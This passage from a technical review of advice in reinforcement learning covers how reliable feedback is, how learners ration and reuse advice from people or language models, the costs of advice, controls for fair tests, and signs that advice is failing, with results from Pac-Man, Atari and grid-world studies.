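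Griffith and colleagues tested wrong estimates of how often feedback is right, using small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A program marked about half the learner's actions and was right 80 per cent of the time. The marks hardly helped when the learner assumed they were right 55 per cent of the time, but it learned even faster assuming 100 per cent than with the correct figure. Overestimating worked because marks accumulated, and the majority of five marks is right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a single mark. Griffith and colleagues recommend a slight overestimate but warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare. A learner exploring a large map may have only one mark for a state, or none.

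The formula also treats every mark as independent evidence. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) points out that a person who misjudges an action once may well do so again. With *C* = 0.8, five repetitions of the same mistake lead the learner to assign the wrong judgement a probability of 99.9 per cent. Shihab and colleagues note that repeated questions to a language model have the same problem.

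Cederborg and colleagues tested the method with 26 people and an assumed reliability of 0.7. On one Pac-Man board, the learner averaged 462 points with their marks, 444 with marks from a program that knew a winning strategy, and 426 with none. The program marked any departure from its own strategy as wrong, while people may have accepted several ways of winning, so agreement with one known solution is a poor measure of reliability. People who were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean "no mistake" gave less useful marks, and the learner's average fell to 447.

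Griffith and colleagues did not estimate an adviser's reliability during learning, leaving that to later work. Advisers can state how sure they are, as in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), but they may be over- or underconfident. Asking them questions with known answers tests their reliability more directly. An adviser who gets 40 out of 50 right has an estimated reliability of 0.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.89. A model-based learner can generate these questions itself, because it can compute the best action wherever its model is accurate. But an adviser who does well on them may do worse in unexplored situations, where the learner most needs help.

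Past reward is a less reliable guide to which adviser to trust. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, gave a model-free learner five advisers who had learned to reach the same goal under different reward schemes. The learner consulted whichever adviser had the highest running total of reward. It chose one adviser 93 per cent of the time, the one with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to caution about early penalties, which is doubtful because another adviser had both a smaller penalty per move and a larger reward for the goal. A running total also favours any adviser that happens to succeed early, because each further success adds to its lead.

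In a separate experiment with a moving goal, learning broke down when advisers were available, or correct, less than 60 per cent of the time. Wrong advice always recommended the worst possible action, and the learner followed all advice. A learner that can reject advice might still learn from a less accurate adviser.

### Rationing advice

Even a reliable adviser has limited time. Early methods for model-free learners used a fixed budget of advice at the start or at random moments. In later methods, the learner asked for advice when it was uncertain or the state was new. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) found that these later methods fail if the adviser arrives late. By then the learner may be confident in a bad policy and may have stopped asking.

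Their method tracks where the adviser has already helped:

1. Two neural networks with different random weights each turn the current state into a list of numbers.
2. The learner divides the squared difference between the lists by a threshold and asks for advice with that probability, up to a maximum of 1.
3. If it asks, it follows the advice and trains one network to match the other in this state.

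If the difference is 0.0004 and the threshold is 0.001, the learner asks for advice with probability 0.4. Only training on advised states shrinks the difference, so practice without the adviser does not stop the learner from asking.

In a test on a small grid, the adviser joined after 25,000 of 100,000 steps. The new method benefited from the advice, but learners that relied on uncertainty or new states did not. Too much advice can also hurt a learner. When the adviser was present on the grid from the start with a budget of 50,000 answers, a learner that used them all at once did badly because it had too little practice with its own policy.

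On five simplified Atari games, the new method had the best average final score with both a small and a large budget. With the large budget, asking at random times was nearly as good. It scored 15.9 per cent above a learner that used its budget at the start, while the new method scored 17.1 per cent above that learner. Asking at random times also had better average performance than the new method over all of training.

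### Reusing advice

*Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), by the same researchers, describes a way to use each answer more than once. A model-free learner collects 10,000 answers and trains a network to predict the adviser's choice. In each new state, it runs the network 100 times with random parts switched off. If the outputs vary little, it treats the state as similar to one the adviser has seen. It uses the prediction only in about half of its episodes, and only when it would otherwise move at random.

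| Game | Times reused | Matched the adviser | Final score, no advice | Final score, advice used once | Final score, advice reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 67,198 | 54% | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 |
| Freeway | 104,770 | 85% | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| Pong | 72,581 | 68% | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 |

The predictions were most accurate in Freeway but helped most in Pong, so accuracy alone does not determine how much reuse helps. Each figure is an average over only three runs.

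*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) continues this work with simulated advisers that are right 100 or 90 per cent of the time. This is an undemanding test, since the language model in Jain and Grossmann's study was right much less often.

### Paying for each question

Recent work also considers whether each question is worth asking. *When and What to Teach* (2026) lets a web-browsing agent try each task alone and considers calling a stronger model only if the agent fails. Shihab and colleagues have the learner predict the possible answers and ask only if the expected benefit exceeds a set threshold. They used two small Qwen language models as advisers in BabyAI grid tasks.

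When the task was to go to an object and the adviser was the smaller one, a learner that never asked for advice had an average return of 0.093. A learner that always asked did worse, with 0.056, and used about 3,400 questions over 60 episodes. A learner that asked selectively reached 0.122 with 75 questions. In another task, advice brought no benefit, but the selective learner still asked roughly 60 questions.

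It is unclear whether the elaborate rule for choosing questions caused the gain. Other learners given the same number of questions did about as well by asking them early. Asking at random times was clearly worse in only one of four comparisons. In a longer run, the advantage over never asking had faded by episode 500 and was no longer statistically significant.

Methods that ration advice often ignore the adviser's competence. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this criticism of methods that use only the learner's confidence to decide when to ask for advice. Under such a method, a learner with low confidence and a bad adviser will use its whole advice budget on bad advice.

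### After the adviser leaves

The last check is to switch off both the advice and random exploration, then test the policy in new episodes. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, a simulated four-legged robot with limited observations scored about 2,500 per episode with guidance, but only about 1,400 without it. The training score would not have shown this difference.

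People are poor judges of whether their own advice has worked. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent on a grid with coloured balls and lava. The system used the corrections to choose among ready-made policies. Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them.

When the new policy was worse overall, participants who watched both policies on the board they had corrected chose the better one only 42.0 per cent of the time. On a board chosen to show the difference between the policies, the figure was 72.7 per cent. In a group that received every update automatically, the new policy was better in 74 per cent of cases on the corrected board but in 65 per cent when averaged over 18 boards. The final test should therefore include maps the adviser did not have in mind.

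### What to measure

Advice can improve one measure and worsen another, as it did in the nail room, where some correct advice sped up early progress but delayed the optimal policy. A useful test therefore reports:

- average reward over a fixed early period
- the number of steps to a threshold chosen in advance, along with how many runs never reached it
- final reward without advice
- harmful events during training, such as falls or collisions
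- the adviser's time, including preparation, checking and waiting for questions.

Suppose a robot makes one move every two seconds and costs $20 an hour to run. The adviser costs $50 an hour, spends three hours writing and checking the advice, and then answers 1,200 questions at 15 seconds each, which takes another five hours.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the threshold | 40,000 | 22,000 |
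| Robot time | 22.2 hours | 12.2 hours |
| Robot cost | $444 | $244 |
| Adviser's time | 0 | 8 hours |
| Adviser's cost | 0 | $400 |
| Total | $444 | $644 |

The advice saves 45 per cent of the moves but makes the training $200 more expensive, so counting moves alone is not enough to judge whether it is worthwhile. If 240 questions were enough, the adviser would need only four hours, and training would cost the same with or without advice. The advice would also be worth its price if it prevented a $300 repair.

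### Controls for a fair test

A learner without advice, the usual baseline, often lacks other information too. Toro Icarte and colleagues' advised learner had the coordinates of every object, while plain R-MAX did not. Random advice can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the other information if it has the same form as the real advice, for example the same formulas with random objects in place of the key and door. For methods that limit the number of questions a learner can ask, one control learner should ask the same number at random times, and another should ask them all at the start.

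Giving the learner deliberately wrong advice tests whether it can recover, as it did after being told to visit every nail. Some of the errors should be systematic, because random errors partly cancel out.

The learners should also have the same total amount of data. If one has 50,000 recorded steps from the adviser and 100,000 of its own, the other should get 150,000 steps. Steps from trial runs and failed versions of the advice also count if they were taken in the real environment.

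Kadkol and Wong also ran the advice without any learning, which is a useful control. Their main task was to fetch a key, unlock a door, put down the key and pick up a box in the next room. They replaced parts of a correct program with random moves and used each damaged program to guide a model-free learner. One program, which moved at random instead of heading for the box, had an average return of about 0.2 by itself. The learner it guided eventually did almost as well as the other guided learners, with a return of around 0.9, while a learner without advice stayed near zero. This guided learner had clearly improved on its advice. Another damaged program scored 0.88 by itself, so a score of 0.9 for the learner it guided is little evidence of improvement.

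### Signs that advice is failing

If a learner's score levels off below the optimum, the advice may be keeping it from finding a better policy. In one of Kadkol and Wong's tests, the advice came from a crude program that reacted only to the square directly ahead. The learner's score levelled off near 0.1, while learners with better programs kept improving. One can test whether the advice is the cause by reducing its weight and increasing exploration. If the score then rises, the advice was probably limiting it. If the optimum is unknown, an optimistic value estimate gives an upper limit on it. In the earlier grid example, a learner stuck at 954 with a limit of 992 can gain at most 38.

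Another sign is that the learner keeps returning to advised states without earning more reward. When Griffith and colleagues turned "right" and "wrong" marks into rewards, Pac-Man moved back and forth between adjacent squares until the ghost came near. Counting visits to advised states reveals the problem, especially if the visits stay frequent after the learner can predict everything that happens there.

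A learner that starts with good scores can also lose them as the adviser's influence fades. When Kadkol and Wong trained a learner to copy the moves of a damaged program, the learner scored well at first, but its score fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. By 2 million steps, the score had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 in most cases where one part of the program was damaged. They think further training overwrote the copied moves before the learner had found better ones.

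An alternative uses the program's runs to estimate which states are promising, but gives every action in a state the same starting value. A learner using this method began near zero because it had no moves to copy. With most programs that had one damaged part, it reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps and did not collapse.
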